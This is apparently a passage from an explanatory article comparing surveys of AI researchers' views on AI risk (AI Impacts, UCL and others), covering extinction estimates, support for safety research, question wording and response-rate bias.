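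Nearly all of the rise came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the publicity that followed cannot explain it. Only 167 people answered the priority question in 2016, but a 19-point rise is still unlikely to be due to chance. The rise does not necessarily mean that individuals changed their minds, because the field had grown quickly and many of the 2022 respondents were probably new to it.

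AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. By then 72 per cent wanted more safety research, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). They disagreed about slowing AI down. When asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent the current speed.

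AI researchers' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, rose slightly between 2023 and 2024. The mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. In 2023, 47 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and in 2024, across three versions of the question, 51 per cent did. The median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, but people tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump when a few of them move from one round number to the next.

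### One greatest worry

In June and July 2024, 4,260 researchers answered a question from a University College London (UCL) survey in their own words: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Only 3 per cent named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (11 per cent), followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (10 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent) and the effect on jobs (7 per cent).

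The UCL team concludes that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology. It wants policymakers and researchers to work on risks that already concern the public, "rather than speculating on future potential risks". When the first results came out, Tech Brew (2025) quoted the team's complaint that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out the range of views in the field.

The 3 per cent depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. It used 51 headings and counted existential risk (3.4 per cent) separately from alignment and control (4.0), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0). Together these cover at most 12 per cent of the answers, because one answer could fall under as many as three headings. But some alignment answers may concern present systems, and merging headings would enlarge other worries too. Nearly 25 per cent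 of the answers mentioned some form of misuse or overuse. Under any grouping, existential risk was the greatest worry of only a small minority.

Even so, the UCL result does not refute the AI Impacts figures, as Portfolio points out. Suppose every researcher puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10 per cent but worries most about misinformation, which is already spreading. AI Impacts would report a median of 10 per cent, UCL would report that nobody named existential risk, and both findings would be accurate. A homeowner who worries most about the mortgage may still insure the house against fire. Conversely, someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might still name it as their greatest worry, because so much would be lost.

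When researchers can rate several dangers, they rank them much as the UCL respondents did. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 and 43 per cent thought the same of two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals. Evidently, more than four in ten researchers can be seriously concerned about a danger that very few would put first.

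Two other studies show how much researchers' answers depend on the form of the question. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks one at a time. They thought 18 of the risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 if things carried on as usual. A loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than extinction. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. About 64 per cent found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but most saw the main dangers in how people would use AI.

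The advice to stop speculating about future risks does not follow from the UCL answers. People said what worried them most, but which research would do the most good also depends on what other work researchers would have to give up to do it.

### Objections to the questions

O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, and that asking for probabilities hides their uncertainty and disagreement. The first objection is fair, since only about one in ten respondents to the 2023 survey had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and Grace and colleagues, who ran it, themselves warn that experts in AI are not experts in forecasting. The objection about hidden disagreement is less convincing, because Grace and colleagues published the spread of answers. 64 per cent of respondents gave some probability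 to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

Scientific American interviewed other critics for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He thought many were written from the viewpoint of people who expect disaster, and some asked respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions about extinction did not specify how extinction would happen. Some researchers also suspect the influence of funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on existential risk from AI. Grace replied that at least one survey ought to find out whether AI researchers share the concern.

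The wording of a question affects the answers. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. In another study, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of unlikely events such as death by lightning.

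Grace doubts that AI researchers would change their answers so much, because those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures than the rest. That evidence is only indirect, but AI Impacts could test this directly by showing half of its next respondents the same examples. In the UCL question, people could name only one worry, so their second choice is unknown.

### Who answered

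| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | About 20,000 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals | 99,516 authors of AI-related papers posted online |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Started the survey | 15% | 7.6% |
| Finished it | 14% | 5.3% |

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that AI Impacts should have included conferences on AI ethics. The UCL team surveyed a broader group, including social scientists who study AI and people who use it in other sciences. The survey results may therefore differ partly because the teams invited different people.

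In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, Grace argues that the UCL survey was weaker in most respects. She puts its response rate at 4 per cent and says the team reported no effort to check whether non-respondents held different views. She also objects that it excluded 20 per cent of the completed surveys. Grace was commenting on an earlier version. The 2026 paper answers part of her criticism by explaining how the team found people to invite and stating that it kept only surveys with recorded consent.

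The 4 per cent figure covers the surveys UCL analysed, while UCL's own figure of 7.6 per cent covers those that people started. AI Impacts' 2023 response rate was at least twice UCL's when both are measured the same way. The gap narrowed in 2024, when only 10 per cent of the people AI Impacts invited responded. It also set aside 23 per cent of the responses because they came from people it had invited by mistake.

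A low response rate skews a survey's results only if the people who reply think differently from those who do not. Suppose researchers who favour more safety research were twice as likely to reply as the others. The 70 per cent who favoured it in the 2023 survey would then correspond to about 54 per cent of everyone invited, which is still a majority. If those who called Russell's problem at least very important were also twice as likely to reply, their share would fall from 54 per cent to about 37 per cent, which is no longer a majority.

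AI Impacts tried to prevent this kind of bias by paying participants and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median estimate of the extinction risk, 5 per cent, which is good evidence that the figure did not come from committed campaigners. But the survey cannot show how people like Dietterich would have answered, and about 15 per cent of those who looked at the questions answered none of them.

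Both surveys probably reached too few people at the companies that build the most capable models. AI Impacts suspects its own sample did because those companies now publish less, and 77 per cent of UCL's respondents worked in universities or research organisations. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published by the non-profit Palisade Research. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not representative.

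### Legitimacy and success

Grace defends collecting such uncertain guesses mainly on the grounds that people used to say nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. The surveys show that this is false, whatever the right probability is. It is also hard to dismiss safety research as a fringe interest within the field, since about 70 per cent of respondents wanted more of it in each of three consecutive surveys. But in 2023, 55 per cent thought that concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

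Opinion surveys cannot show whether safety research makes AI systems safer. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risks carefully, and they did not have to give evidence for their predictions. Experts can also misjudge which work will succeed even when they are right that a problem deserves work, as the early hopes for cystic fibrosis gene therapy showed.
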